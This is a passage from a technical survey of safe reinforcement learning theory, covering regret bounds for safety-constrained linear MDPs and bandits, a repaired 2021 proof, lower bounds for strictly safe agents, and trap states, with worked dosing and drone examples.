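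On Frozen Lake, Turchetta and colleagues gave the teacher three interventions. Two moved the student back to where it was one step earlier, and the third, stricter one sent it back to the start. Students trained only with the third explored too little to reach the goal. Those trained only with the gentler two stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes in a way that would be impossible without the teacher. The best teaching policy, found after training 30 students, began with a gentle intervention and then switched to the strict one. Students without a teacher also learned sensible policies, but failed thousands of times during training.

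Amani and colleagues concluded that RSLUCB-QVI learns faster than CISR because it performed about as well with episodes of 1,000 steps, where CISR had used 10,000. But the two methods were tested on different tasks. In the CISR experiments, the student moved in the chosen direction only 80% of the time and had to learn from an image of the whole map, using a neural network.

RSLUCB-QVI started with much more information, because Amani and colleagues built its features from the known transition probabilities, solving equations so that the linear model would fit the game exactly. Two moves with the same chances of leading to each square therefore have the same features, and the agent can apply what it learns about one to the other from the beginning. Anyone who could build such features for a real task would already know the transition probabilities. If they also had a list of the dangerous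 squares, they could build a shield without learning the costs.

During training, RSLUCB-QVI needs a known safe action in every state, whereas CISR needs a system that can physically stop the student and return it to safety, such as one that prevents an aircraft from stalling.

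## The gap in the 2021 regret proof and how it was closed

The regret bound for SLUCB-QVI depends on a margin of error for the agent's value estimates. Amani and colleagues took the size of this margin from the analysis of LSVI-UCB, where the available actions are the same in every episode. In 2025, Roknilamouki and colleagues pointed out that the derivation doesn't cover an agent whose available actions change with its data. They proved that a slightly larger margin works for star-convex sets and designed a new algorithm for some sets that are not star-convex.

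### Why the proof counts value functions

The agent uses the same data to compute state values and to average them, so those values may be too high in the states that happened to come up often.

In an extreme case, this would make the estimate worthless. Suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 next states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 100 times. A function that assigns 1 to every state the agent reached and 0 to the others has an average of 1 over the data, but its true expected value is at most 0.1, because the agent reached at most 100 of the 1,000 states. Such a large error would be almost impossible for a function chosen before the data came in.

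Value functions in LSVI-UCB are much less flexible than this. A vector of d weights and a d × d matrix of uncertainties determine the score of every action in every state. Before any data come in, one can therefore write down a list of functions that includes a close match for every value function the algorithm might produce. The covering number is the length of the shortest list that does this to a chosen accuracy. With an accuracy of 0.1, for example, every possible value function must be within 0.1 of some function on the list, in every state.

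The proof then bounds the error for all the functions on the list at once. A longer list requires a wider margin, but the margin grows slowly. For normally distributed errors and a total failure probability of 1%, a standard bound gives a margin of 3.3 standard errors for one function and 6.2 for a million. The margin grows like the square root of the logarithm of the covering number. For LSVI-UCB, the list is made by rounding each weight and matrix entry to a fine grid. The logarithm of the list's length is then of order d², so the margin is proportional to d.

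### How certified sets break the count

Rounding works for LSVI-UCB because small changes in the scores change the highest score only slightly. If no action's score changes by more than 0.01, the highest score cannot fall by more than 0.01, because the previous best action is still available. If the agent is restricted to certified actions, that action may no longer be available, and the highest score could then fall by more than 0.01.

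Suppose patients differ in their sensitivity u, a known number between 0.5 and 1. A dose of x has benefit x and mean toxicity slope × u × x, and the toxicity limit is again 0.4. The drug comes as a liquid for doses up to 0.25 and as a 0.5 tablet that can't be split. The agent knows the benefit of every dose but has to estimate the slope.

For a patient with u = 0.8, the tablet's highest plausible toxicity is 0.4 times the highest plausible slope. If that slope is 0.99, the toxicity is at most 0.396, so the agent certifies the tablet and the patient's state has a value of 0.5. If the highest plausible slope is 1.01, the toxicity could be 0.404, so the agent can give only the liquid and the value is 0.25. Two runs can therefore have identical scores for every dose but very different values for the same state.

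The jump happens at a different slope, 0.8/u, for each kind of patient. If it happened at the same slope for all of them, the list could include one function for each side. But for any two different estimates of the highest plausible slope that lie between 0.8 and 1.6, however close, there is some patient whose jump falls between them. Their value functions differ by 0.25 for that patient, so no function can be within 0.1 of both. If u can take any value in its range, no finite list can include a function within 0.1 of every value function.

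Roknilamouki and colleagues prove a similar result for a problem where actions lie between 0 and 1/3 or between 2/3 and 1. In that problem, the list needs at least as many functions as there are states. The margin depends only on the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of a million functions would still be manageable. The requirement becomes a serious difficulty when states include continuous quantities such as position and speed, because there are then infinitely many states.

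### What the error affects

The published regret bounds for SLUCB-QVI and its variant RSLUCB-QVI, which chooses actions at random, both depend on the faulty step. The error left them unproved, but it was not evidence that either algorithm performs badly.

The gap doesn't affect SLUCB-QVI's safety guarantee. Amani and colleagues' proof that certified actions are safe requires only that the true cost weights lie in their confidence set. The agent fits these weights to direct readings of the cost, without using its value estimates. The cost function is fixed from the start, so the proof doesn't need a list of possible functions. The bound by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues is enough, because it allows for actions that depend on earlier readings.

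The safety proof in Roknilamouki and colleagues' paper has the same basis. It allows a failure probability of δ for each of the H steps, or Hδ in total, so limiting the total to 1% over ten steps means setting δ to 0.001.

### Objective–Constraint Decomposition

Star-convexity removes the jump in the dosing example. If the agent can give any dose up to 0.5, it can still certify a dose of 0.495 for the patient with u = 0.8 when the highest plausible slope is 1.01. The value falls by 0.005 instead of 0.25.

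Roknilamouki and colleagues turn this observation into a proof by separating the two ways in which value functions can differ. One is the scores they give to actions, and the other is the safety test that determines which actions are available. They call the method Objective–Constraint Decomposition, or OCD:

1. Take any two value functions, V₁ and V₂, that the algorithm might produce.
2. Define a third function, V₃, with the scores of V₁ and the safety test of V₂. The difference between V₁ and V₂ is then at most |V₁ − V₃| + |V₃ − V₂|.
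3. Bound |V₃ − V₂| as in LSVI-UCB. Both functions take the maximum over the same actions, so they differ by no more than the scores do.
4. Bound |V₁ − V₃| using star-convexity. Both functions use the same scores, but the available actions differ.

For the last step, let D be the largest amount by which the two tests can disagree about an action's highest plausible cost. The best action under the first test has a highest plausible cost of at most τ there, so under the second test it has at most τ + D. Now move this action towards the known safe action, keeping a fraction α of the distance between them. Its highest plausible cost under the second test becomes at most

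c0 + α(Δ + D)

which equals τ when α = Δ/(Δ + D). Star-convexity guarantees that the agent can take this intermediate action. If D is small, α is close to 1 and the action earns almost as much as before. The loss is at most D/Δ times the sum of H and the largest ordinary exploration bonus. The same argument with the tests exchanged bounds the difference in the other direction.

For the patient with u = 0.8, changing the highest plausible slope from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the toxicity of a 0.5 dose by 0.008. With Δ = 0.4, α is 0.4/0.408, or about 0.98, so the argument guarantees the agent can still certify a dose of 0.49.

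The derivation of the enlarged bonus used the same kind of move, with the agent's uncertainty about the cost in place of D.

### The repaired regret bound

A finite list is now possible, but a small safety gap makes it longer. Because the loss depends on D/Δ, the grid for rounding the parameters of the safety test must become finer as Δ shrinks. The length of the list grows like a power of 1/Δ, and its logarithm like log(1/Δ). Leaving out constants, the margin for value estimates changes as follows:

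| | Margin for value estimates |
|---|---|
| 2021 proof | dH√log(dT/δ) |
| Repaired proof | dH√log(dT/(Δδ)) |

The difference is small. For a run the size of the 2021 simulations (d = 5, T = 30,000 and δ = 0.01), a gap of 0.1 widens the margin by about 7% and a gap of 0.01 widens it by about 13%. The algorithm hardly changes, apart from the size and form of its bonus.

Roknilamouki and colleagues state the repaired bound in their abstract as

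(1 + 1/Δ) × √(log(1/Δ) × d³H⁴K)

up to other logarithmic factors. They write τ where Δ appears here, because they shift all costs so that the known safe action costs zero. The limit then equals the safety gap.

Their full theorem is stronger than this summary. Leaving out constants and the remaining logarithms, it bounds regret by

√(log(1/Δ) × d³H⁴K) + √(d²H⁴K)/Δ

so the factor 1/Δ multiplies only the second, smaller term. In the 2021 bound, the factor κ = 2H/Δ + 1 multiplied √(d³H⁴K). When the gap is small, the repaired bound is therefore lower by a factor of order H√d, or about 22 for five features and ten steps. The improvement comes from the more selective bonus, which applies the factor 2H/Δ only to the margin for costs. That margin is narrower than the one for value estimates because it doesn't have to cover a list of value functions.

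The 2025 paper covers only deterministic policies, so it doesn't repair the regret bound for RSLUCB-QVI. The same method should work for RSLUCB-QVI, with random mixing in place of the intermediate action.

### An algorithm for sets with gaps

OCD fails when the agent cannot take the intermediate action, as with the tablet or the car that must either wait or merge quickly. For some of these problems, Roknilamouki and colleagues propose NCS-LSVI, short for Non-Convex Safe Least Squares Value Iteration. It requires intermediate actions in only two places. This requirement, which they call the Local Point Assumption, has two parts:

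- **Near the known safe action:** the agent can change the action's features by a small distance ε in any direction in which features can vary. The distance must be less than Δ/√d, which ensures that all these actions are safe.
- **Near the limit:** if a safe action's cost is within ι of the limit, the agent can also move from it in a straight line towards the known safe action, at least until the cost has fallen to τ − ι.

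Suppose the known safe dose is 0.1 and the agent can give doses from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.4 to 0.6. With a toxicity slope of 0.8 and a limit of 0.4, the best safe dose is 0.5. Both parts hold despite the gap between 0.2 and 0.4. The first holds with ε = 0.1. The second holds with ι = 0.08, because the doses with toxicity between 0.32 and 0.4 are those from 0.4 to 0.5, all of which are available.

This assumption is not simply weaker than star-convexity, because a star-convex set can violate it. For example, if an agent can give varying doses of drug P or drug Q but no mixture, its choices are star-convex around zero, but it cannot move away from zero in every direction. A finite set of separate actions, such as the four moves in Frozen Lake, satisfies neither condition.

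NCS-LSVI has two phases:

1. For the first K′ episodes, at every step, take a random action whose features are at distance ε from those of the known safe action.
2. In all later episodes, run the repaired version of SLUCB-QVI, using the data from both phases.

The random actions provide data about every direction, so the first phase reduces uncertainty about all costs, including those of actions the agent has never tried. This phase lasts until the margin of error on every action's cost is at most ι/4. By then, the agent has certified every action whose cost is at least ι/2 below the limit. Small changes in the safety test can no longer remove actions well inside the limit. They can still remove actions close to it, but under the second part of the assumption, each of these has a nearby substitute. OCD and the argument for the enlarged bonus then work again.

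This first phase only has to make the certified set stable, whereas the first phase of Safe-LUCB has to certify the best action or come close to it. The enlarged bonus then leads the agent to the limit, so the length of the first phase grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

### The price of the first phase

The regret bound has the same order as in the star-convex case, plus a term of order 1/(ε²ι²) for the first phase. Halving either distance, ε or ι, quadruples this term. The term becomes negligible compared with √K over many episodes, but it can be very large in practice.

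The theorem requires about 32dβ²/(ε²ι²) episodes of exploration, where β is the margin for costs. With six features and ε = ι = 0.1, this is more than 11 million episodes, even with noiseless cost readings. The agent may collect very little reward during exploration because it stays close to the known safe action. In the slides for their talk *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safe Constraints*, Roknilamouki and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm could avoid this dependence on ε and ι.

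### The merging car

Roknilamouki and colleagues tested NCS-LSVI on a simulated car that has three time steps to travel as far as possible. The best choice is to accelerate and merge ahead of another car, while the known safe policy sets a very low target speed of 0.001. The agent doesn't know how strongly the controls affect the car's speed, so it has to learn which actions keep the car in its lane.

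A module trained beforehand blocks actions that lead to dangerous speeds, between 1/16 and 1/4, at the first step, so the agent doesn't have to learn how to avoid the other car. Blocking these actions creates the gap between waiting and merging. In a summary for general readers, Roknilamouki and colleagues report that the car completed every route without a collision, though this was largely due to the module.

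The researchers ran the first, exploratory phase for 1, 300 or 2,000 episodes, with ε = 0.1. The car stayed in its lane in all three cases, and regret was sublinear with 2,000 episodes. They also ran a test without the first phase and without the other car, whose removal makes the set of actions star-convex. Regret was again sublinear and the car never left its lane, consistent with the repaired theorem.

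However, the simulation is a weak test of the theorems. The longest first phase was thousands of times shorter than the 11 million episodes calculated above for the same ε and number of features, although the paper doesn't give a value for ι. The description of the set-up also wrongly gives the total number of episodes as 1,000, which is fewer than the longest first phase alone. The researchers restricted the actions to a grid with a spacing of 1/8 to make the optimisation manageable, whereas the Local Point Assumption requires continuous ranges.

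The car isn't a linear MDP either. When it accelerates at an intermediate rate, it ends up at an intermediate position, whereas a linear MDP would put it at each of the two outer positions half the time. The good results therefore suggest that NCS-LSVI can work even when the conditions of its theorem don't hold, at least on a small problem with a three-step horizon.

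## What must be known beforehand for strict safety and low regret

SLUCB-QVI and its successors rely on substantial prior knowledge: a safe action in every state, a cost function simple enough that measuring the cost of one action helps estimate the cost of others, and a safety gap that is not too small. Better algorithms can relax these requirements only so far, because some limits apply to every strictly safe agent.

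### A safe first action

The agent chooses its first action before it has any data. Suppose a doctor has ten drugs, only one is safe, and nothing indicates which one. The doctor may choose at random, but the probabilities can't depend on which drug is safe, and at least one drug is chosen with probability 10% or less. If that drug is the safe one, the first patient receives an unsafe drug with probability at least 90%.

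Shi and colleagues assume a known safe starting point because, without one, an agent cannot avoid unsafe actions in its first episode. Liaw and Plaut describe an extreme case, the "Heaven or Hell problem", where the agent can only guess which of two actions brings unlimited reward and which brings unlimited harm.

The agent needs to know beforehand that an action is safe, but not how safe it is. In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024), the agent starts by repeating the safe action until it has rough estimates of the action's safety gap Δ and reward r0, where the highest possible reward is 1. Estimating a gap of Δ from noisy observations takes on the order of 1/Δ² rounds, and each round adds at most 1 − r0 to the regret. When the gap is small, this initial phase therefore adds regret of order (1 − r0)/Δ², up to a logarithmic factor.

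### Safe actions that reveal too little

A known safe action is not enough if the agent can't learn anything useful from it. In the earlier example, drugs P and Q have toxicity slopes of 0.8 and 0.5, and the limit is 0.4. P is a liquid, but suppose Q now comes only in unsplittable tablets of 0.4 and 0.8. The agent knows that neither slope exceeds 2, so it can start with small doses of P.

The best treatment is the larger tablet of Q, with a benefit of 0.8 and a toxicity of exactly 0.4. The agent raises the dose of P to 0.5 and stays there, because readings from P, however many it takes, can't rule out that Q's slope is 2. With that slope, even the smaller tablet of Q would have a toxicity of 0.8. The agent therefore loses 0.3 with every patient, or 3,000 over 10,000 patients.

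Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, prove that no strictly safe algorithm can escape from such a position. Their result applies if there is a set of safe actions with two properties:

- Even an agent that knew the exact cost of every action in the set could not be sure that any action outside it is safe.
- The best action in the set earns at least c less than the best safe action overall.

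An agent that starts with this set then has regret of at least cT after T rounds.

The proof compares the true situation, where Q's slope is 0.5, with one where it is 2. Until the agent gives its first tablet, both situations produce the same readings with the same probabilities, so the agent is equally likely to ever give a tablet in either. If the slope is 2, both tablets are unsafe, and strict safety limits that probability to δ. The same limit therefore applies in the true situation. With δ = 0.01, in at least 99% of runs the agent never gives a tablet, although both are safe.

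Prior knowledge can let the agent cross the break between the two groups of actions safely. Suppose Q's slope is 0.48 instead of 0.5, and pharmacologists know Q is at most 0.6 times as toxic as P. Once the agent has established that P's slope is below 0.83, it knows the larger tablet's toxicity is at most 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.398. It can then switch to that tablet without trying anything in between.

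For finite lists of actions, Sridharan and Yoo assume that any two plausible cost functions differ by at least a fixed amount on some action known to be safe at the start. The agent can then repeat the most informative safe action until only one cost function is left. Without any such link between actions, the agent has no safe way to learn which other actions are safe. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that if every action has its own separate cost, the agent learns nothing about the others by taking the known safe one.

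### Turning a good choice into a safe one

Sridharan and Yoo also give a general algorithm for problems where safe actions do reveal enough. The rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round. After each round, the agent finds out what every action would have earned, but it gets a noisy cost reading only for the action it took. In each round, it does the following:

1. Use a regression method to predict costs, and keep every cost function that is close enough to the predictions so far.
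2. Work out the candidate set and the certified set from these functions.
3. Let an ordinary online learning method, which ignores safety, propose an action from the candidate set.
4. Apply a mapping that turns the proposal into a certified action, and take that action.

The best safe action is in the candidate set with high probability, so the proposals have low regret relative to it. The remaining task is to control the reward lost in step 4.

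For linear costs, the mapping shrinks the proposed action towards zero until it is certified. In the dosing example, when slopes from 0.6 to 1.0 are plausible, the largest candidate dose is 0.67 and the largest certified dose is 0.4. If the learning method proposes 0.67, the mapping multiplies it by 0.6.

Sridharan and Yoo measure the difficulty of safe learning by comparing what the mapping loses with what the agent can learn from the safer action:

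difficulty of a round = reward lost through the mapping − κ × range of plausible costs of the action taken

κ sets how much reward the agent can give up for a given amount of uncertainty. A wide range of plausible costs means the agent still has a lot to learn from the action. Replacing a dose of 0.67 with 0.4 loses 0.27 of benefit. The plausible costs of a 0.4 dose run from 0.24 to 0.40, a range of 0.16. With κ = 2.5, the difficulty is 0.27 − 2.5 × 0.16 = −0.13, which is negative, so the information is worth more than the lost benefit.

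With the tablets, the mapping replaces 0.8 of Q with 0.5 of P, a loss of 0.3. As readings accumulate, the range of plausible costs for P shrinks towards zero, so the difficulty approaches 0.3 for any κ.

Apart from a small term for chance, the regret is at most the total difficulty, plus κ times the total range of plausible costs over all actions taken, plus the regret of the ordinary learning method. When costs are linear in d features, the total range grows only like d√T, up to logarithmic factors, because each reading narrows the later ranges.

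If the agent knows from the start that all actions within distance b of zero are safe, a κ of order 1/b keeps the difficulty at or below zero in every round. In the dosing example, if the slope is at most 1, b is 0.4 and κ = 2.5 is always enough. For linear rewards and a convex set of actions, the regret is of order d√T/b, which grows more slowly with T than the T^(2/3) regret of Chaudhary and Kalathil's method.

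Sridharan and Yoo also prove a converse. If, for some κ, the average difficulty stays above zero in the long run under every mapping, no strictly safe agent can have sublinear regret. This result assumes that rewards are fixed and that every unsafe action earns as much as the best safe one. It also assumes that the agent can determine the cost function to any given accuracy after a finite number of informative readings.

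For more general costs, the positive result is mainly an existence proof. It doesn't provide a practical learning method for step 3, and finding the best mapping is itself a hard optimisation problem. The paper gives concrete algorithms for linear constraints and for a non-linear extension of them.

An agent that only has to keep net violation low doesn't need the mapping. It can take the proposed actions directly, which in the tablet example means trying one. For linear costs, its net violation then grows no faster than about √T.

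### How much a small safety gap must cost

Even if safe actions are informative, a small safety gap slows learning down. Pacchiano and colleagues prove a lower bound for linear contextual bandits, one-state problems in which the available actions may change from round to round. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which its regret is at least the larger of

d√T / 59 and (1 − r0) / (21Δ²)

provided the run is long enough. When the second expression is the larger, "long enough" means about 22/Δ² rounds.

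The expression with √T is the usual regret from learning the rewards. To derive the expression with Δ, the proof uses two problems that differ only in the cost of one option. In the first problem, this option's cost is 2Δ above the limit, and another option with the same cost earns more, so trying the first option wastes reward. In the second problem, the first option's cost is Δ below the limit, and the agent should use it instead of the known safe option.

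The agent may mix options as long as the average cost stays within the limit, so it can try the doubtful option safely. But the two possible costs are only 3Δ apart and the readings have a standard deviation of 1, so telling the costs apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials. Each trial can waste reward proportional to 1 − r0.

The expression with Δ is the larger one as long as

√T < 2.8 × (1 − r0) / (dΔ²)

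With five features and r0 = 0.5, a gap of 0.01 makes it larger for runs of up to about 7.9 million rounds. With a gap of 0.1, it would be larger only for runs of up to about 790 rounds, which is below the theorem's minimum of nearly 2,200.

The algorithm in the same paper has regret of order (1 + (1 − r0)/Δ) × d√T. The table compares the two bounds after a million rounds, again with five features and r0 = 0.5. The upper bound leaves out constants and logarithms.

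| Safety gap Δ | No algorithm can guarantee less than | Upper bound for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 238 | 255,000 |
| 0.005 | 952 | 505,000 |

An agent that repeated the known safe action a million times would lose at most 500,000, so the upper bound in the last row does not guarantee a better result than that.

The two bounds also depend on Δ differently. In the upper bound, 1/Δ multiplies √T, so a small gap increases regret for as long as the agent runs. In the lower bound, the 1/Δ² term does not grow with T, so the √T term eventually exceeds it. An algorithm with regret of order d√T + (1 − r0)/Δ² would be consistent with the lower bound, but nobody has found one for this problem or proved that none exists. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the square in 1/Δ² is the best possible.

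For episode budgets, Zuo and Stradi confined most of the dependence on Δ to a one-time term by first finding a safer policy than the known one. This doesn't help in the hard problems above, because no option there is safer than the known safe one.

The agent needs a smaller bonus when the known safe action has a high reward r0, because moving towards that action loses at most 1 − r0. The multiplier is 2(1 − r0)/Δ + 1. With a gap Δ of 0.1, this is 21 if r0 is 0 and 3 if r0 is 0.9.

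Shi and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for K episodes of H steps, which is the larger of dH√K/23 and H/(24Δ²). Here Δ is the smallest gap at any step, minus an allowance for how much the cost can vary with the next state. They conclude that regret must depend on Δ, which is right for the term that doesn't grow with K. But in their upper bound, of order dH³√(dK)/Δ, Δ divides the term that grows with K, and the lower bound doesn't show that this is necessary. They say the two bounds match within a factor of H²√d, but this omits a factor of 1/Δ, which is 100 when Δ is 0.01.

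### Safety margins that run out

In the problems so far, the limit applies separately to each round, so the agent can repeat a safe measurement any number of times. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies controllers whose measurements can use up a limited safety margin. A single policy must be safe under every plausible version of the system. In the main examples, the probability of any violation during T rounds must be at most 1/T² under each version.

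One example is a device that may be healthy or worn. In each round, the controller picks a command u between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of u. If the device is worn, the command uses up u² of its thermal headroom, which starts at 2 and never recovers. A healthy device uses none. A sensor reads u plus noise if the device is worn and only noise if it is healthy, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

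Over 10,000 rounds, a controller given the information that the device is healthy would collect a total reward of 10,000, while one that stays within the headroom of a worn device can collect at most 141, by giving a tiny command every round.

Before exceeding the worn device's budget, the controller needs data that favour "healthy" over "worn" by a factor of around 100 million, because it may be wrong with a probability of only 1/10,000². While it stays within that budget, the squares of its commands add up to at most 2, so the natural logarithm of the factor averages at most 1, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. More rounds don't help, because the budget limits the total evidence.

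In Saligrama's terms, a commitment is the first action that leaves no safe continuation under the alternative. The reading from that action comes too late to justify taking it. If I is the most evidence the controller can collect before committing, on the same logarithmic scale, the controller must lose about ½e^(−I) of the reward at stake, which here is 18%, or about 1,800. If any degree of wear from zero upwards is plausible, the fraction approaches one half, because a slightly worn device is even harder to tell from a healthy one.

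Saligrama's result on unknown constraints has the same structure. A controller has two controls, p and q, and one of them draws on a hidden safety margin. In fact it is q, so the controller could use p freely, but it doesn't know this. Regret grows linearly under these conditions:

- **System:** a quantity x follows x′ = ρx + w − p, where x′ is its next value, 0 < ρ < 1 and 0 < w ≤ U. Both controls lie between 0 and U. Without control, x stays at its starting level of w/(1 − ρ).
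- **Objective:** each round costs x′² + λ(p² + q²), and the controller tries to keep the total low. Control must be worthwhile, which means λw² < (w/(1 − ρ))².
- **Margin:** it starts at a known d0 > 0, falls by the amount of the active control in every round, and must not drop below zero. It never refills.
- **Information:** the controller sees x, but learns about the active control only from a reading with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
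- **Safety:** the probability of a violation is at most 1/T² whichever control is active. All the other parameters stay fixed as T grows.

In the long run, every such controller has an average regret per round of at least

½ × [(w/(1 − ρ))² − λw²] × e^(−β), where β = min(4d0², 2Ud0)/(2σ²)

With ρ = 0.5 and all other parameters equal to 1, the cost is 4 per round if the controller leaves x alone, but soon falls to about 1 if it keeps p at 1. The formula then gives an average regret of at least 0.55 per round for any uniformly safe controller, however long it runs.

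In this version the controls can't be negative. A second version allows negative controls, and the margin falls by the square of the active control, so reversing a control doesn't restore the margin. Regret is still linear if λ < 1/(1 + ρ)².

These results depend on how the controller gets its information. If the device had a gauge for the remaining headroom, a short safe test would leave a worn device with less headroom than a healthy one. The controller could then stop and read the gauge repeatedly to tell which it has, at no further risk. The limit on evidence also disappears if the margin refills at a steady rate.

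Regret is also sublinear if the controller can repeat a safe and informative test. In Saligrama's example, a vehicle with brakes of unknown strength must stop before a wall. The controller picks a speed that is safe for the weakest brakes still plausible, brakes fully, and measures the deceleration. It then returns the vehicle to the start and tries again, a little faster if the data allow. Regret is of order √(T log T) if the brakes don't change. The dosing example works the same way, because each patient comes with a fresh limit.

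A controller with limited evidence can do better than one that prepares for every possibility. In a simulation with a fault in one of eight components, the controller could check one component per round for 36 rounds, then had to divide its effort among all the components it had not ruled out. It narrowed the list to 3.6 components on average and earned 0.39 per round over the whole run, compared with 0.16 without narrowing and 1 for a controller given the fault's location.

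### When the safe option is to do nothing

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that always has a safe action but learns nothing from taking it. In each round, the agent receives an input and either abstains, which is the safe action and earns exactly zero, or commits by running a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose an unlimited amount. Harm counts only through the reward, so there is no separate limit on it.

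To make learning possible, Liaw and Plaut assume that committing is beneficial for one fully familiar input and that the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. An input's distance from the familiar one measures how unusual it is.

An agent that ignores this distance can have infinite expected regret from the first round alone. This happens if it always commits in that round, the reward for committing is 1 − L × distance, and very unusual inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite.

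Caution can't help if all the inputs are too unusual. Suppose there are T rounds and every input is at distance T. Committing might earn 1 every time or 1 − LT every time. As with the tablets of drug Q, what the agent knows for certain doesn't determine which, and it can find out only by committing. With T = 1,000 and L = 0.1, a single attempt loses 99 in the bad case, while never committing loses 1,000 in the good case. Both losses grow in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

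Sublinear regret is possible if the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains on inputs outside a trusted region around the familiar input. Inside the region, the possible harm is limited because rewards can change only so fast, so the algorithm commits unless its data already show that committing is harmful. The region is larger for longer runs.

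This is weaker than strict safety because the agent may do limited harm while it learns. The regret bound also grows exponentially with the number of input features, so the bound is mainly useful when there are few features.

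## Actions that are safe now but lead to states with no safe action

SLUCB-QVI and its repaired version assume that every state has a safe action. This gives the agent a safe place to start, but it also rules out traps, which are states where every action is unsafe. Since the agent can always stay within the limit at the next step, it can judge whether an action is safe by that action's cost alone. Real systems do have traps. For example, a car approaching a junction too fast on ice may not have broken any limit yet, but braking can't stop it in time.

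Earlier work on traps assumed that each action leads to a single known next state. In 2023, Shi and colleagues proved a regret bound for problems in which chance affects where an action leads.

### Working backwards from the last step

To rule out traps, the definition of safety has to cover the future as well as the present. Zuo and colleagues write it as a calculation that starts at the last step of the episode and works backwards:

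- An action is safe if its cost is at most τ and every state it can lead to is safe at the next step.
- A state is safe if it has at least one safe action.
- After the last step, every state counts as safe.

Suppose a drone has three moves to cross some hills. The cost of a move is the wind's strain on the drone, and the limit is 0.4.

| Step | State | Action | Cost | Possible next states | Safe? |
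|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | gorge | fly on | 0.7 | – | no |
| 3 | gorge | turn back | 0.9 | – | no |
| 3 | meadow | land | 0.2 | – | yes |
| 2 | valley | follow the river | 0.2 | gorge | no |
| 2 | ridge | low path | 0.1 | meadow (99%) or gorge (1%) | no |
| 2 | ridge | high path | 0.3 | meadow | yes |
| 1 | start | enter the valley | 0.1 | valley | no |
| 1 | start | climb to the ridge | 0.3 | ridge | yes |

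The gorge has no safe action, and the valley leads only to the gorge, so the valley is unsafe too. Entering the valley is therefore unsafe, even though it is the move with the lower cost at the start. Looking one step ahead would not reveal the problem, because the move from the valley to the gorge has a cost of only 0.2. The drone breaks the limit at step 3, two moves after it enters the valley.

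The low path is unsafe because it has a 1% chance of leading into the gorge. The definition depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. But rare transitions are hard to learn about, and a drone that took the low path 100 times would have a 37% chance of never ending up in the gorge.

If the agent knows all the costs and possible transitions, planning is no harder than before. The agent removes the unsafe actions, much as a classical shield does, and applies the Bellman equation to the rest. Removing them can also make rewards easier to learn. Zuo and colleagues prove that, for any safe policy, random transitions contribute at most BS²/4 to the variance of the total reward, where B is the largest number of random transitions on any safe path and S is the largest difference in expected later reward between the possible next states. The drone's only safe route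 has no random transitions, so B is zero even though the low path is random.

### How the certified part of the graph grows

Shi and colleagues treat the case where the agent has to learn the costs and the transition probabilities. At the start, it knows:

- the reward function;
- which next states each action can lead to, but not their probabilities;
- a safe policy, including every state that the policy might reach and the cost of one transition at each step.

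Shi and colleagues argue that no safe algorithm can have sublinear regret without knowing the possible next states, although this is a strong requirement. Suppose the low path always leads to the meadow and brings the most reward. An agent that cannot rule out the gorge must avoid the low path forever, so its regret grows linearly. If the path can instead lead to the gorge and the agent wrongly rules that out, the agent may fly into the gorge.

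In their model, the cost of an action can also depend on the next state, and the limit must hold for every next state that is possible. Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, works as follows:

1. For a fixed number of early episodes, explore only among the states and actions of the known safe policy.
2. Before each later episode, use all the cost readings to compute the highest plausible cost of every transition.
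3. Start at the last step and work backwards. Certify an action if all its possible transitions have a highest plausible cost within the limit and lead to certified states. Certify a state if it has a certified action.
4. In each state, take the certified action with the highest optimistic score.

Certification can spread backwards through several steps at once. Suppose the true cost of flying on through the gorge were 0.35, and readings from similar places lowered its highest plausible cost to 0.4. The gorge would become a certified state. If the agent already knew the other costs well, the same calculation would then certify following the river, taking the low path and entering the valley.

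Uncertainty about one cost at step 3 can keep the agent from making the best choice at step 1, even if it knows every cost at step 1 exactly. The enlarged bonus in SLUCB-QVI covers only the action's own cost. LSVI-NEW adds a bonus for the most uncertain later transition in the certified graph. Another bonus depends on the uncertainty of the first move, because that move determines which later states the agent can reach and learn about.

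LSVI-NEW also needs more computation than SLUCB-QVI, because it must look ahead and certify states before it enters them. If every step can lead to ten new states, looking five steps ahead involves 100,000 states.

The regret bound is proportional to √K/Δ, like the one published for SLUCB-QVI, so traps do not make it grow faster with the number of episodes. But Δ is now the ordinary safety gap minus an allowance for how much the cost can vary with the next state. On the drone's safe route, the highest cost is 0.3 and the gap is 0.1. With an allowance of 0.06, Δ would be 0.04 and the bound would be 2.5 times as large. With an allowance of 0.1 or more, there would be no bound. The lower bound shows that some dependence on Δ is unavoidable.

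When LSVI-NEW fits its value weights, it uses for each past episode the value function it had computed before that episode began. The episode's data therefore cannot have influenced the function that the agent averages over them, so the counting problem in the 2021 proof does not arise in the same way.

The regret bound requires two further assumptions that the safety guarantee does not: star-convexity, and that a small change to a safe action has only a small effect on rewards and all later steps. The second assumption allows outcomes to change abruptly between safe and unsafe actions, but it rules out cases where a small change to a safe action leads to a very different safe route. The regret bound does not cover the drone, because the drone chooses from a few separate moves.

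In some linear MDPs, an algorithm can stay out of the unsafe states. The drone problem, for example, is a linear MDP if each of its eight state-action pairs has its own feature, and the drone can avoid the gorge. The reason Shi and colleagues give for avoiding linear MDPs is therefore too strong. They write that any state in such a model can eventually be reached from any other, so no algorithm could stay out of the unsafe ones.

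### Known limits and unknown dynamics

In many applications, the agent is given the limit on the state but has to learn what its controls do. For example, a heating system may have to keep a room within a given temperature range without a model of how quickly the room warms up. Whether a control is safe depends on the temperature it leads to, so the system still has to learn which controls are safe.

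The standard test problem is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. In one dimension, the state x is the deviation from a target, such as degrees above 20°C. The control u might be heating power, with negative values for cooling. The next deviation is

x′ = ax + bu + w

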